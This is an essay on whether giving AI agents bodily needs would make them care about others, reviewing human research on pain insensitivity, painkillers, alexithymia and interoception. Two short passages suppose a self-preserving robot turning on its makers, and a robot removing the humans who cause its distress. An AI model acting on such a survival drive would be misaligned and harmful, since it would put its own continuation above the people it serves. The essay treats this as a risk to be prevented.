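# Does having needs make an agent care? What human empathy research shows

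## The claim that an agent with needs of its own will care about others

Homeostasis is the work a body does to keep internal states such as temperature and energy within the range it needs to survive. A cold person, for example, shivers and looks for a coat. Most robots have no such needs. They pursue the goals their designers gave them, and it makes no difference to them whether they succeed or burn out their motors. Some neuroscientists and roboticists propose building machines that have to keep their own bodies from failing. They hope this need would lead the machines to care about others, as it supposedly does in humans.

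Engineers tend to think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) asked whose goals those are. An organism has goals of its own because the need to stay alive underlies everything else it does. They wanted to give a robot the same "meta-goal" of self-preservation, along with a soft body and internal signals that would guide it roughly as feelings guide an animal. They expected to gain equivalents of feeling, better performance across a range of environments, and a platform for research on consciousness, but they did not list kindness among the benefits. When they write of machines that "care about what they do or think", they mean that the machines would care about their own actions and thoughts, not about others.

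Man and Damasio address the worry that a clever robot with a survival drive might turn on its makers. They think it would not if, for example, it could also "know about the feelings of others", meaning that it had empathy. They propose two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. The second rule would be unnecessary if the first led to empathy, so they do not claim that a vulnerable machine will care about others just because it is vulnerable.

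Accounts of the argument tend to leave out that condition. According to ScienceAlert, the pair argue that robots will get better at empathy as they get better at feelings in general. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) cites them for the idea that machines striving for internal balance may "potentially express empathetic responses", but does not mention the second rule.

Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, made a stronger claim four years later in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argued that work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions and perform the right response, but neglects feeling. They think this promotes "sociopathic" behaviour. Their proposal again combines vulnerability and empathy, but this time they say that artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI is "necessary" to prevent such behaviour.

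Crable's January 2026 article from Damasio's university, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, describes how the scheme might work in software. The program would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good actions would restore it. This fits poorly with the claim that care grows out of need, because the designers would have to decide which actions are undesired and connect them to the health variables. The morality would come from the designers, and the machine's needs would only make it comply.

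### Four reactions to someone crying

"Empathy" covers several responses that can occur separately. Suppose a man in a café sees a woman at the next table read a message on her phone and start to cry. If he works out that she has had bad news, that is cognitive empathy, which means knowing what another person feels without necessarily feeling it. If his own throat tightens because she is crying, that is affective empathy, which means feeling something like what she feels because she feels it. He may also feel for her and want things to go better for her. Psychologists call this empathic concern, or compassion, and he can have it while staying calm. Or her crying may upset him on his own account, so that he mostly wants it to stop. This is personal distress, and he could relieve it by moving to another table without helping her.

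Say he brings her a glass of water. This is prosocial behaviour, which means action that benefits others, whatever its motive. Any of the four reactions could have led him to do it, as could a wish to look good in front of the waiter.

Robot researchers have mostly worked with the first two. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) reviews some three decades of empathic robots and on-screen characters. It divides empathy into affective empathy, which automatically matches another's emotion, and cognitive empathy, which relies on taking the other's perspective. The other two matter more to whether an agent with needs of its own would care about others. A machine that matched a person's misery and reacted with personal distress would have full affective empathy, but it might not help anyone.

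### From a body that can fail to concern for a stranger

The proposals run several claims together. Pulled apart, the argument has five steps:

1. The agent has needs.
2. The needs give it feelings.
3. It uses its own feelings to represent another's.
4. The represented state moves it to help.
5. This extends to beings unlike itself.

The first step, giving an agent needs of its own, is the easy one to build. An agent is vulnerable here if it has a body or internal state that can fail, so that it must act to maintain itself. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) add that vulnerability involves a vicious circle, because "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". A hungry animal, for example, hunts badly. In the standard engineering version, the agent has an internal variable such as energy, a target value for it called the set point, and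 a "drive" D that grows as the variable strays from the set point. At each moment the agent earns a reward of β(D now − D next), where β is a scaling constant, so the reward is positive whenever its drive falls. This reward depends only on the agent's own state, so it is not surprising that agents with needs and nothing more never learned to share food in Yoshida and Man's simulations.

It is not obvious that having needs gives an agent feelings. A Roomba drives back to its charger when its battery is low, and Lim and Yalçin ask what separates a robot that has a low battery from one that feels bad about it. Mind Matters (2020) pointed out that termites also regulate themselves, with very little thought. Damasio connects feelings to interoception, the sensing of one's own bodily state. On his account, a brain region called the insula maps signals such as heat, pain and muscle ache onto emotional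 experience. Damasio and Damasio go further in *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking*, where they make feelings the source of consciousness. The 2019 paper makes a much weaker claim about robots. According to a passage that Nerdist quotes, homeostatic robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling", even if they never had an inner life like a human's.

Needs clearly produce feelings in humans; hunger, for example, hurts. But people differ in how well they sense their bodies and name their feelings, and some have alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. If the third step is right, people with alexithymia should also have difficulty understanding other people.

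The third step rests on an old intuition that someone who has never felt a thing cannot really understand it in others. A weak version says only that one's own experience helps, while a strong version says it is necessary. The strong version already looks doubtful for cognitive empathy, since large language models have no body to look after, yet Lim and Yalçin grant that they produce impressive, context-aware empathic replies from text alone. Christov-Moore and colleagues would answer that this is the kind of performance they criticized in 2023. They may be right, but then the body has to contribute to affective empathy or the motive to help, rather than to knowing what people feel.

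Most of the difficulty is in that motive, the fourth step. An agent can understand what others feel and use that knowledge to harm them, as con men and torturers do. Sharing the feeling is not obviously safer, because an agent that suffers when others suffer wants its own suffering to end, and helping is only one way to end it. Lim and Yalçin warn that a robot driven to reduce its own pain might try to eliminate the sources of that pain, which could include the humans who came to it for empathy.

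One way around the problem is homeostatic coupling, which makes one agent's internal state depend directly on another's, so that the other's need counts as its own. Damasio has recently come close to asking for this. Crable quotes him as saying that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Such an agent would have a reason to help, but that reason would come from the coupling, which leaves open how much having needs contributes.

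The last step would matter most to the owner of such a robot, because the robot would have to care about a being unlike itself. The evidence from humans is not encouraging. *In praise of empathic AI* describes human empathy as demanding, tiring, and something people tend to avoid, especially for strangers and out-groups, the people they don't count as their own. Yet all of those strangers have human bodies that get hungry and bleed. A robot whose "hunger" is a battery reading has much less in common with its owner than two human strangers have with each other.

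Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), again including Damasio, offer another argument that skips the middle of this one in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They start from an agent that can die and must therefore keep its options open. They call an agent's capacity to influence the variety of its future states "empowerment". Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so over a long enough horizon the agent benefits from keeping useful partners alive and able to act. The researchers add that an agent unsure of its own boundaries may start to treat reliable, well-coordinated partners as part of itself.

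The first half of the argument doesn't require fellow feeling, which makes it easier to engineer but also less like care. If I look after my neighbour because my survival depends on him, my concern will end when that dependence does. The claim is limited to settings where agents depend on one another enough, and the hope that concern will outlast dependence rests on the second half of the argument, where the partner becomes part of the self.

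### Sufficient, necessary or contributing

"Vulnerability leads to care" can mean that vulnerability alone produces care (the sufficient reading), that care is impossible without it (the necessary reading), or that it helps produce care when other conditions are present (the contributing reading). Different findings count against each reading.

The existence of callous people with ordinary bodily needs counts against the claim that needs are enough to make an agent care. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse and shallow emotion, and people who have it still get hungry and can still die. Crable remarks that human sociopaths, unlike AI, at least fear what might happen to themselves. This comparison is meant to show why machines need vulnerability, but it uses people who are vulnerable and still do not care. A defender could reply that such people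 have the needs but lack the feelings that normally follow from them. That may be true, but it concedes that needs alone are not enough.

The claim that care requires needs is much harder to test on people, because everyone is vulnerable. A kind person who has never felt pain would show that care does not require pain. But that person still gets hungry and lonely and will die, so the case would not settle whether care requires needs of some kind. The 2023 paper nevertheless asserts that it does. In 2025 Christov-Moore and colleagues wrote, more cautiously, that robust alignment (AI goals that stay in line with human values) "might only emerge" from something that lives under these conditions. Even a firm result about humans would not settle the question for machines, since engineers might be able to produce care in a different way than evolution may have. A machine might also be harmless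 without caring about anyone, so "necessary for care" and "necessary to prevent sociopathic robots" are separate claims.

The contributing reading is the most plausible, but also the easiest to defend against contrary evidence. If hardship makes one person kind and another cruel, its defenders can always say that the second lacked one of the "other things". For the reading to be worth testing, they have to name those things in advance and predict that, when those things are present, people who feel their own needs more strongly will care more about others. A single null result would not count against the reading, but several studies that found no such relation, or found that need makes people less helpful, would.

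### How to read the numbers

Empathy studies often report their results as a correlation, r, which measures how closely two things vary together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Psychologists usually treat 0.1 as small and 0.3 as moderate. With an r of 0.3, someone in the top half on one measure has about a 60% chance of being in the top half on the other, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation alone does not show which thing caused the other, or whether a third thing caused both.

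A standardized difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At a d of 0.5, the average member of the higher group outscores about 69% of the lower group, so the groups still overlap a great deal. The figure is 58% at a d of 0.2 and 79% at 0.8.

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. Pooling reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a flaw that all the studies share. If researchers didn't publish their disappointing results, the pooled estimate will be too high. An average near zero can also come from studies that found opposite effects.

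What the studies measured matters at least as much as the size of the effect. Most empathy research uses questionnaires, in which people rate how well statements about sympathy or distress describe them. These are cheap and somewhat informative, but they record how people see themselves, or would like to see themselves. Someone who values kindness may score high and still not help a beggar. If people also report their own hardships in the same questionnaire, a habit of giving strong answers can by itself produce a correlation between hardship and empathy.

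When someone gives up money, time or safety to help another person, the act is hard to dismiss as talk. It still doesn't reveal the motive, because people also make sacrifices to look generous, avoid guilt or relieve their own distress at what they see. Anonymity removes much of the motive to look generous. If leaving is easy, relieving distress is a weaker explanation for helping, since someone who only wants relief can leave.

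## People who cannot feel pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, have never felt pain because the thin nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals don't work. They can still feel touch, and they think as well as anyone else. If an agent must have felt something before it can understand it in others, these people should be unable to understand other people's pain.

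Paul, a man with the condition, says in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes* that he has trouble showing empathy to people in pain because it is hard to understand something he doesn't feel. But when researchers tested a group of people with the condition, they found a much smaller empathy deficit than expected.

### Accident videos without faces

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer studied twelve patients insensitive to pain for *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The patients did not wince or pull away from prolonged pinpricks, hard pinches, or 50°C heat on their limbs and faces, as the blogger Neurocritic recounts in *Misery and Empathy* (2006).

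The patients and a control group judged other people's pain in three ways. They read about situations, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated how much each would hurt. They looked for pain in people's faces. They also watched clips from a website of home-video accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar and a woman falling on a treadmill. These clips gave no visible or audible sign of how the injured person felt.

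The patients rated the written situations much as the controls did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. The groups differed only on the accident clips. The patients gave these lower and more variable ratings and were less upset by them.

This pattern makes sense because people who cannot feel pain have still heard that dental drilling hurts, and they can learn to read a grimace. When the face is hidden, the viewer has to judge the pain from the fall itself, and remembering a painful fall probably helps. A parent with the condition might notice at once that a crying child is hurt, but underestimate the injury if the child keeps quiet.

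On a questionnaire about affective empathy, the patients scored about the same on average as the controls. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but the controls' scores had no such relation to their ratings. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people who cannot feel pain may greatly underestimate it in others unless they have enough empathy to compensate. That is plausible, but a correlation among twelve people can easily be due to chance.

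Later writers have sometimes simplified these results. *The Anatomy of Suffering*, a review of research on felt and observed pain, calls the patients' responses to other people's pain "blunted". That is true of their responses to the accident clips but not to the faces, and in everyday life people in pain usually show it.

### Does seeing pain use the brain's own pain system?

Brain imaging had led researchers to expect a larger deficit. Singer and colleagues (2004) scanned sixteen women while either the woman or her partner, seated beside the scanner, received painful shocks to the hand. The front of the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, a region near the brain's midline, responded in both cases. Areas that register where and how something touches the body responded only to the woman's own shocks. Many studies have since found a similar overlap, which suggested that people understand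 another's pain by weakly simulating it themselves.

If people empathize with pain by copying their own past experience of it, those who have never felt pain should have nothing to copy. Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron (2009) scanned thirteen patients who cannot feel pain and thirteen controls while they looked at pictures of body parts in painful situations, and then at pained faces. The researchers asked them to imagine how the person in the picture felt. According to ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), the researchers expected weaker responses from the patients in the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex. Both regions responded normally.

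The researchers proposed that these regions register how distressing a sight is, whether or not the viewer has ever felt the pain in question. Jarrett (2009) notes in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that the same regions respond to grief and social exclusion. Activity in these regions was correlated with bodily arousal in the controls but not in the patients. Higher empathy scores were correlated with more activity in midline areas that people use to take another's perspective, but only in the patients. The patients may have needed deliberate thought to reach a response that came more automatically to the controls.

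*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* also raises the possibility that a brain develops differently when it grows up without pain, so studying these patients may reveal little about how other people respond to pain. That is a good objection to using the patients to explain ordinary empathy, but it doesn't support the claim that empathy for pain requires pain. If their brains learned to respond in a different way, then empathy for pain can develop without feeling pain.

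The insula also responds in people born without a limb when they see an injury to the body part they lack, according to *Pain suffering and the self*. Ordinary people can also empathize with pain they haven't experienced themselves. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2009) asked volunteers to empathize with patients who felt no pain during surgical procedures but found a soft touch painful. The volunteers' insula and cingulate cortex responded to this unfamiliar pain as they did to ordinary pain. When a procedure looked painful but didn't hurt the patient, the volunteers also used brain areas involved in telling self from other and in overriding a first reaction, apparently because they had to set aside their own idea of what hurts.

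Researchers still disagree about how much ordinary people draw on their own pain when they see someone else's. Feeling pain and seeing it activate some of the same brain regions, but this doesn't settle the question, because the smallest unit in a brain scan covers thousands of neurons, which may be doing different things. The insula and mid-cingulate cortex also respond to almost anything that grabs attention. The overlap was only partial even in early studies. Ochsner et al. (2008) found that felt pain activated parts of the insula involved in sensing the body, while observed pain activated areas involved in reading social cues.

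Krishnan and colleagues (2016) made the strongest case against a shared code for felt and observed pain. They gave volunteers painful heat and showed them pictures of injured hands and feet, then compared the fine-grained patterns of brain activity. One pattern tracked the volunteers' own pain and another tracked their response to the pictures, but neither responded to the other stimulus. Later work with similar methods gives more support to a shared code. Patterns trained on observed injuries and pained faces had a common core in the middle of the insula, and they also predicted the heat pain that people felt themselves.

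Recordings from cells are more direct. Sutherland (2019) reports in *Emotional Mirror Neurons Respond to Pain in Self and Others* that some cells in the rat cingulate cortex respond both when the rat is hurt and when it sees another rat hurt. In humans, Soyman and colleagues used electrodes that surgeons had already implanted in patients for medical reasons. The patients watched clips of a woman in varying amounts of pain (Medical Xpress, 2022). Activity in the insula rose with how much pain they perceived in her, but this alone doesn't show that the same cells handle the patients' own pain.

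A reasonable compromise is that feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain share some features, such as arousal and unpleasantness, and perhaps something specific to pain, without being the same experience. But even a complete overlap would only show how people usually perceive pain in others, not that they have to perceive it that way.

### Painkillers and empathy

Scans show only which things happen together, so researchers have to change a person's pain to find out whether it affects their empathy. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues did this in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* (2015) by giving about half of their 102 participants a placebo, an inactive pill presented as a strong painkiller. All the participants then received electric shocks and watched another person receive them.

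The placebo group reported less pain from their own shocks than the control group (d = 0.79). They also thought the other person was in less pain (d = 0.52) and found it less unpleasant to watch (d = 0.44), even though the researchers had told them that the pill did nothing for the other person. They also had less activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex, though the drop in the right insula was not clear for the other person's pain.

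In a second experiment, all 50 participants took the fake painkiller, and half also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. The naltrexone group reported feeling more pain themselves, judged the other person to be in more pain, and found watching more unpleasant. Rütgen and colleagues concluded that empathy for pain is partly based on one's own pain.

A more mundane possibility is that someone whose own shocks hardly hurt guesses that the other person's don't hurt much either. That would be a mistake in judging from one's own case, and it doesn't require the brain to copy the other person's pain. Beliefs about the pill could also have affected the ratings.

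In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to remove those beliefs. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, and told them that both were meant to improve the brain scan. They expected naltrexone to increase pain and empathy, but people on naltrexone reported less pain from their own shocks (d = 0.43) and less unpleasantness when the other person was shocked (d = 0.36). Their estimates of the other person's pain did not clearly change.

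The two effects moved together, which is somewhat encouraging for the theory even though they moved in the wrong direction. But the sample was small, the drop in unpleasantness was only just statistically significant, and naltrexone didn't affect how long people could keep a hand in cold water. The scans, which might have helped explain the result, failed for technical reasons. Braunstein and colleagues also note that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory in Vienna and still need independent replication.

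The same laboratory has had trouble repeating the effect. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered study, with predictions and analysis fixed in advance. A fake painkiller again reduced people's own pain, but the 45 people who took it rated another person's pain, and their own discomfort at it, about the same as 45 controls did (d at most 0.15).

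The experiment is still valuable because it measured how much people helped. On each trial, participants could rest while a partner received six shocks, or squeeze a handgrip to spare the partner between one and five of them. The partner was an actor who received no shocks, but the participants didn't know that. The placebo group helped less often than the controls when the effort would spare the partner only one shock, but as often when it would spare two or more. They also squeezed very slightly less hard when helping, though not when they could win money for themselves.

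So dulling people's pain made them a little less helpful when their help could do little good. In an exploratory analysis, Hartmann and colleagues found that people who reported less pain of their own also felt less discomfort at their partner's pain, and that people who felt less discomfort helped less. This suggests one way that feeling pain could affect helping, but the evidence is weak because the placebo had not lowered discomfort in the group as a whole.

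Other ways of reducing pain give mixed results. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, researchers used a placebo gel to numb one hand of each of 45 volunteers. The volunteers' empathy for other people's injuries to the same hand did not fall. If people copy others' pain, they don't seem to copy it body part by body part. But hypnosis that reduced people's own pain also weakened their brain responses to pain in others.

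Real painkillers may have a similar effect. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2016) found that acetaminophen (paracetamol) reduced empathy for other people's pain. Acetaminophen doesn't work through the opioid system, so this finding does more than repeat the Vienna result. But if the drug slightly dulls all feelings, that would also reduce empathy, and the finding would tell us little about pain in particular.

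The painkiller research modestly supports the contributing reading. Feeling pain probably makes other people's pain somewhat harder to watch, and may make people slightly more willing to relieve it. The research can't support the necessary reading, because all the participants had felt pain for most of their lives and lost only some of it for an hour or two.

### "I know how you feel"

Across four studies with 803 participants, *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020) found that people who had been through the same trouble as someone else understood that person's feelings less well. If having felt something helps people understand it in others, they should have understood them better. The researchers had expected that result, and most people believe the same, including about four in five of the participants asked in two of the studies.

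The participants watched videos of young women talking about something painful in their lives, such as a partner who seemed to be cheating or a parent who was ill. They rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions, including anger, fear and guilt, and the researchers compared these ratings with the woman's own. The more familiar participants said they were with the kind of experience a woman described, the less accurate their ratings were. The pooled estimate was −0.37, a moderate effect on a scale that can be read much like a correlation.

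In the fourth study, people who had been through something similar felt more personal distress while watching, and those who felt more distress were less accurate. This explained part of the gap. In the second study, participants who first rated how they themselves would feel in the woman's situation were also less accurate about her. People seem to remember their own bad breakup and stop listening to her account.

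Similar experience also increased empathic concern, and people who felt more concern were slightly more accurate. The increase in concern matters more to the question of care than the drop in accuracy. Someone who has had a sick parent may misread how a friend feels about her own sick parent and still want very much to help. However, people who have come through a hardship sometimes judge others going through it more harshly.

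The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers could not control who had been cheated on, so people with similar experiences may have differed from the rest in other ways. The familiarity question also covered the experiences of people the participant knew. People who habitually give strong answers would report more familiarity and also tend to overrate the speaker's emotions, which could explain some of the correlation. That habit doesn't easily explain why the effect disappeared in the first two studies when participants imagined themselves in the woman's place.

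Even a true effect of zero would be a problem for the idea that shared experience brings understanding. An earlier, smaller study by Hodges and colleagues (2010) found roughly no effect. Women who had given birth were no better than other women at telling what new mothers felt. More pain also doesn't seem to bring a stronger bodily response to the pain of others. People with chronic pain show weaker responses in the brain's touch areas when they watch someone else in pain, according to *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*.

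### Pain is only one need

The claim that an agent must have needs in order to care has a narrow form and a broad one. In the narrow form, an agent can empathize with someone only if it has felt the same thing they feel. Patients who cannot feel pain are good evidence against this. They recognized pain in faces, reported as much affective empathy as other people, and had normal responses in the brain regions that supposedly copy other people's pain. A robot would not need an artificial version of human pain to notice that its owner was hurt, though it might do worse when the owner showed no sign of it.

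The broad form of the claim is that an agent must have some needs and feelings of its own in order to care. Studying people who cannot feel pain can't test this, because they still have hunger, fear and grief. Paul, for example, felt no pain, but as a child he wanted crisps so badly that he broke his own fingers in front of his parents when they wouldn't give him any before dinner.

Jarrett suggests that the patients may have drawn on grief or exclusion to make sense of physical pain. Doctors have described a patient with the condition whose only known experience of pain was a headache after the death of someone she loved. If the patients did build their empathy from other kinds of suffering, an agent can empathize without feelings that closely match another's, but it may still need some feelings of its own.

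Danziger and his colleagues measured what the patients perceived and felt but gave them no chance to help anyone, so these studies also didn't test whether the patients cared about others.

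## People who have trouble sensing or naming their own feelings

A woman with alexithymia feels pain like anyone else, but she might notice a tight chest and not know whether she is frightened, angry or getting ill. If people draw on their own feelings to understand and care about others, she should find both harder than most people do, and someone who senses their own body unusually well should find both easier. Psychologists have tested these predictions, but measuring how well people sense their bodies has proved very difficult.

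### Counting heartbeats

*Knowing your own heart* (2015) presents evidence that interoception has three separate parts. Accuracy is how well someone detects what their body is doing, as measured by an objective test. Sensibility is what people report about their own sensing, such as how much attention they pay to their bodies. Awareness is insight into one's own accuracy, which means being confident when right and unsure when wrong. An anxious man may notice every flutter in his chest and still be wrong about how fast his heart is beating. If he is also certain he is right, he has high sensibility but poor accuracy and awareness.

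Researchers have mostly measured accuracy by asking people to count their heartbeats. In a trial from *Do interoception and attending to the upper limbs affect body ownership*, the participant wears a loose sensor on one finger and silently counts the beats they feel between a start cue and a stop cue. The cues are 40 seconds apart, but the participant doesn't know that, and they may not take their pulse. The usual score is:

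score = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| ÷ recorded beats

A perfect count scores 1. If Anna's heart beats 48 times and she feels 36 of the beats, she scores 1 − 12/48, or 0.75. Ben's heart also beats 48 times, but he feels none of them. He knows that hearts beat about once a second, guesses that 40 seconds have passed, and answers 40. He scores 0.83, which is higher than Anna's score.

Many people seem to do some of what Ben did. Desmedt, Corneille and colleagues (2020), in *Contribution of time estimation and knowledge to heartbeat counting task performance*, varied the task's instructions and found that with the original instructions, people relied partly on elapsed time and on what they knew about heart rates. According to *Interoceptive Accuracy Scores from the Heartbeat Counting Task are Problematic*, the number of beats people report correlates at only 0.16 with the number that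 occurred. More than 95% of the errors are undercounts, so a high score may partly reflect a willingness to report more beats. When researchers changed the rate of patients' pacemakers, the patients kept reporting about the same number of beats.

In the main alternative to counting heartbeats, people hear a series of beeps and judge whether they are in time with their heart, so knowing the average heart rate doesn't help. But Murphy (2023) reports in *Interoception* that scores on the two tasks are only weakly correlated (r = 0.21) and that about 70% of people fail the most rigorous heartbeat tests. People also differ in how soon after a heartbeat they feel it, so the same beep can seem in time to one person and late to another. *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* concludes that the simplest version of the beep task is also a poor test. Murphy regrets relying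 on counting in earlier work and has decided not to publish the remaining counting data.

These problems weaken the evidence both for and against a link between interoception and empathy. If a study finds no relation between heartbeat counting and empathy, the test may have failed to measure interoception. If it does find one, the people with high scores may simply know more about heart rates.

### Sensing the body and empathy

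*Linking the inner and outer mental representations of the body* (Canino, Torchia and colleagues, 2024) pooled 21 studies with 3,466 participants. People with better interoceptive accuracy, and people who reported more sensitivity to their bodies, did better on measures of social cognition. The relation was stronger for empathy than for working out what others think. The theory predicts this, but empathy here is a broad category, so the result doesn't show whether people who sense their bodies well feel more concern for others or just more distress.

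Some individual studies have not found the expected link between sensing one's own body and empathy. In *Heartfelt empathy?*, Ainley, Maister and Tsakiris (2015) ran four experiments and found no association between performance on a heartbeat task and several tests of empathy. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, a survey of more than 500 people, found that those who rated themselves as better at sensing their bodies also rated themselves higher on cognitive empathy, but not on affective empathy. If people share others' feelings by way of their own bodies, affective empathy should have shown the stronger relation. People who consider themselves perceptive may rate themselves highly at both sensing their own bodies and understanding other people's minds.

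Alexithymia should be closely related to poor interoception, but the evidence depends on how interoception is measured. *How does Heartbeat Counting Task performance relate to theoretically-relevant mental health outcomes?* (2022) pooled 133 studies of heartbeat counting and found no significant association between performance and alexithymia. *A systematic review and meta analysis of the relationship between subjective interoception and alexithymia* covered 32 studies that used questionnaires. It found that people with more alexithymia reported more confusion about bodily signals and less trust in them, but also more attention to them. They seem to notice many of these signals but have trouble making sense of them.

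### Alexithymia or autism?

Autistic people have a reputation for lacking empathy. About half of them also have severe alexithymia, compared with about a tenth of people in general. In *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia*, Bird, Silani and colleagues (2010) investigated whether autism or alexithymia accounts for weaker empathy.

The researchers recruited 18 autistic men and 18 men without autism, chosen so that both groups had a similar range of alexithymia scores. As in Singer's 2004 study, a companion sat beside the scanner, though here it could be a relative or friend. A coloured arrow showed whether the man or his companion would get the next electric shock, and a dark arrow meant that it would hurt. The man in the scanner could see only his companion's hand. This mattered because some autistic people pay little attention to faces, which might have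 looked like a lack of empathy in a test that used pained expressions.

Bird and colleagues looked at the front of the left insula, where responses to felt and observed pain overlap. The more severe a man's alexithymia, the less this region responded when his companion was about to be hurt. The correlation was −0.51 in the autistic group and −0.54 in the other group. Once they took alexithymia into account, autism made no difference to the region's response.

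The study had only 18 men in each group, so the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about −0.8, and it could easily have missed a modest effect of autism. The alexithymic men may also have paid less attention to the arrows, which alone would weaken the insula's response.

The men with more alexithymia also rated their companion's shocks about as unpleasant as the other men did. Bird and colleagues suggest that they may have answered from the common knowledge that a friend's pain is supposed to be unpleasant, rather than from what they felt. That is possible, and the same problem arises whenever researchers ask people who can't identify their feelings how they feel. But the ratings may also have been honest, in which case the weaker brain response made little difference to how much the men minded.

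Bird and Cook (2013), in *Mixed emotions*, extended the idea to all the emotional difficulties that researchers had attributed to autism, arguing that alexithymia causes them wherever they occur. The evidence since then is mixed, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*. In *Empathic Accuracy and Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Young Adults*, for example, alexithymia did not explain why autistic participants scored lower on empathy. *No Words for Feelings?* (2020) reported that after more than twenty years of brain scans, researchers had not found a consistent pattern of brain activity behind altered empathy in alexithymia.

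### More distress, about as much concern

Many studies of alexithymia use a questionnaire that scores empathic concern, personal distress and perspective-taking separately, and the results differ a great deal between the scales. *Empathy in Clinical Practice* surveyed nearly 1,900 physicians. Those with more alexithymia said they were worse at taking another person's point of view (r = −0.25), but they reported almost as much concern for others (r = −0.08). They also reported more personal distress (d = 0.39 between groups). Physicians may be an unusually caring group, so the correlation with concern could be different in other populations.

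Other groups show the same increase in distress. *Disguised Emotion in Alexithymia* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested 200 adults and found that those with high alexithymia had intact empathy skills but were more prone to distress at others' suffering. Among the 30 or so autistic adults in *Empathic Accuracy and Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Young Adults*, alexithymia correlated with distress at 0.48 and with concern at −0.33. The correlation with concern was not statistically significant, but it is too large to dismiss in such a small sample. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* also found more distress in people with more alexithymia, and an autism diagnosis did not improve the prediction of distress.

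No comparably large meta-analysis relates alexithymia directly to concern and distress. The closest, *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, combines 72 articles but relates all three to psychopathy. People with more psychopathic traits had more alexithymia and less concern. They also had slightly less personal distress (r = −0.14). Alexithymic people usually report more distress, so alexithymia doesn't look like a mild form of callousness.

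Perhaps people who can't tell what they are feeling find it harder to calm down, or to recognize that they are upset about someone else. But most questions on the distress scale are about whether people become overwhelmed in emergencies, and someone who is confused by their own emotions might answer yes without being especially moved by anyone's suffering.

The evidence on recognizing feelings is less clear. In *Alexithymia and Social Cognition in the General Population*, Lo Presti, Di Tella and Adenzato (2026) found that people with more alexithymia did worse on cognitive and affective empathy but no worse at recognizing emotions in others. But *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* describes an experiment in which highly alexithymic people saw less pain in faces. Alexithymia may cause more difficulty when people have to work out a feeling from a situation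 than when the feeling is plain to see.

### Do they help less?

FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and Mobbs, in *Alexithymia decreases altruism in real social decisions*, gave people a distressing task in which they could help someone in pain. Highly alexithymic people helped less. They also reported less distress, which contradicts the questionnaire studies. What people report feeling while watching someone suffer is probably better evidence than how they describe themselves in general, though alexithymic people may misreport both.

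*Alexithymic But Not Autistic Traits Impair Prosocial Behavior* tested how healthy volunteers divided up resources. People with more alexithymia were less generous, while autistic traits made no difference.

Trouble sensing or naming one's own feelings probably has only a small effect on prosocial behaviour. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, difficulty describing feelings accounted for only 0.1% of the differences in prosocial behaviour. Another part of alexithymia, a habit of thinking about outside events instead of feelings, accounted for 2.4%, and empathic concern for 4.9%. This fits the theory poorly, because difficulty describing feelings is closer to what the theory says should matter. Someone who pays little attention to feelings of any kind could be less helpful simply because they aren't interested in other people's.

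*People with higher interoceptive sensitivity are more altruistic* (Piech, Strelchuk and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct test of whether sensing one's body causes generosity. Thirty people made 60 choices between money for themselves and money for an anonymous stranger, such as 52p for themselves or £1.04 for the other person. Two of the choices, picked at random, were for real money. They then did 16 rounds of the beep task, and those who were better at it gave more (r = 0.44). The same relation appeared in a second experiment with 57 people (r = 0.32). Scores on an empathy questionnaire didn't predict giving in either experiment.

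In the first experiment, participants gave the stranger an average of £32 across all 60 choices, and those who scored 10 points higher on heartbeat detection gave about £5 more on average. So in the second experiment, Piech and colleagues trained some participants by telling them after each round whether they were right. Their detection improved by about 10%, but they became no more generous.

This counts against the idea that people give more because they feel their heartbeats more clearly when they choose, but it is weaker evidence against a slower effect. The training lasted one short session, and an improvement of 10 points on this test is only one or two more correct answers out of 16. Piech and colleagues suspect that the link forms over years, as people act generously and notice how it feels. If so, generosity may shape how people read their bodies as much as the reverse.

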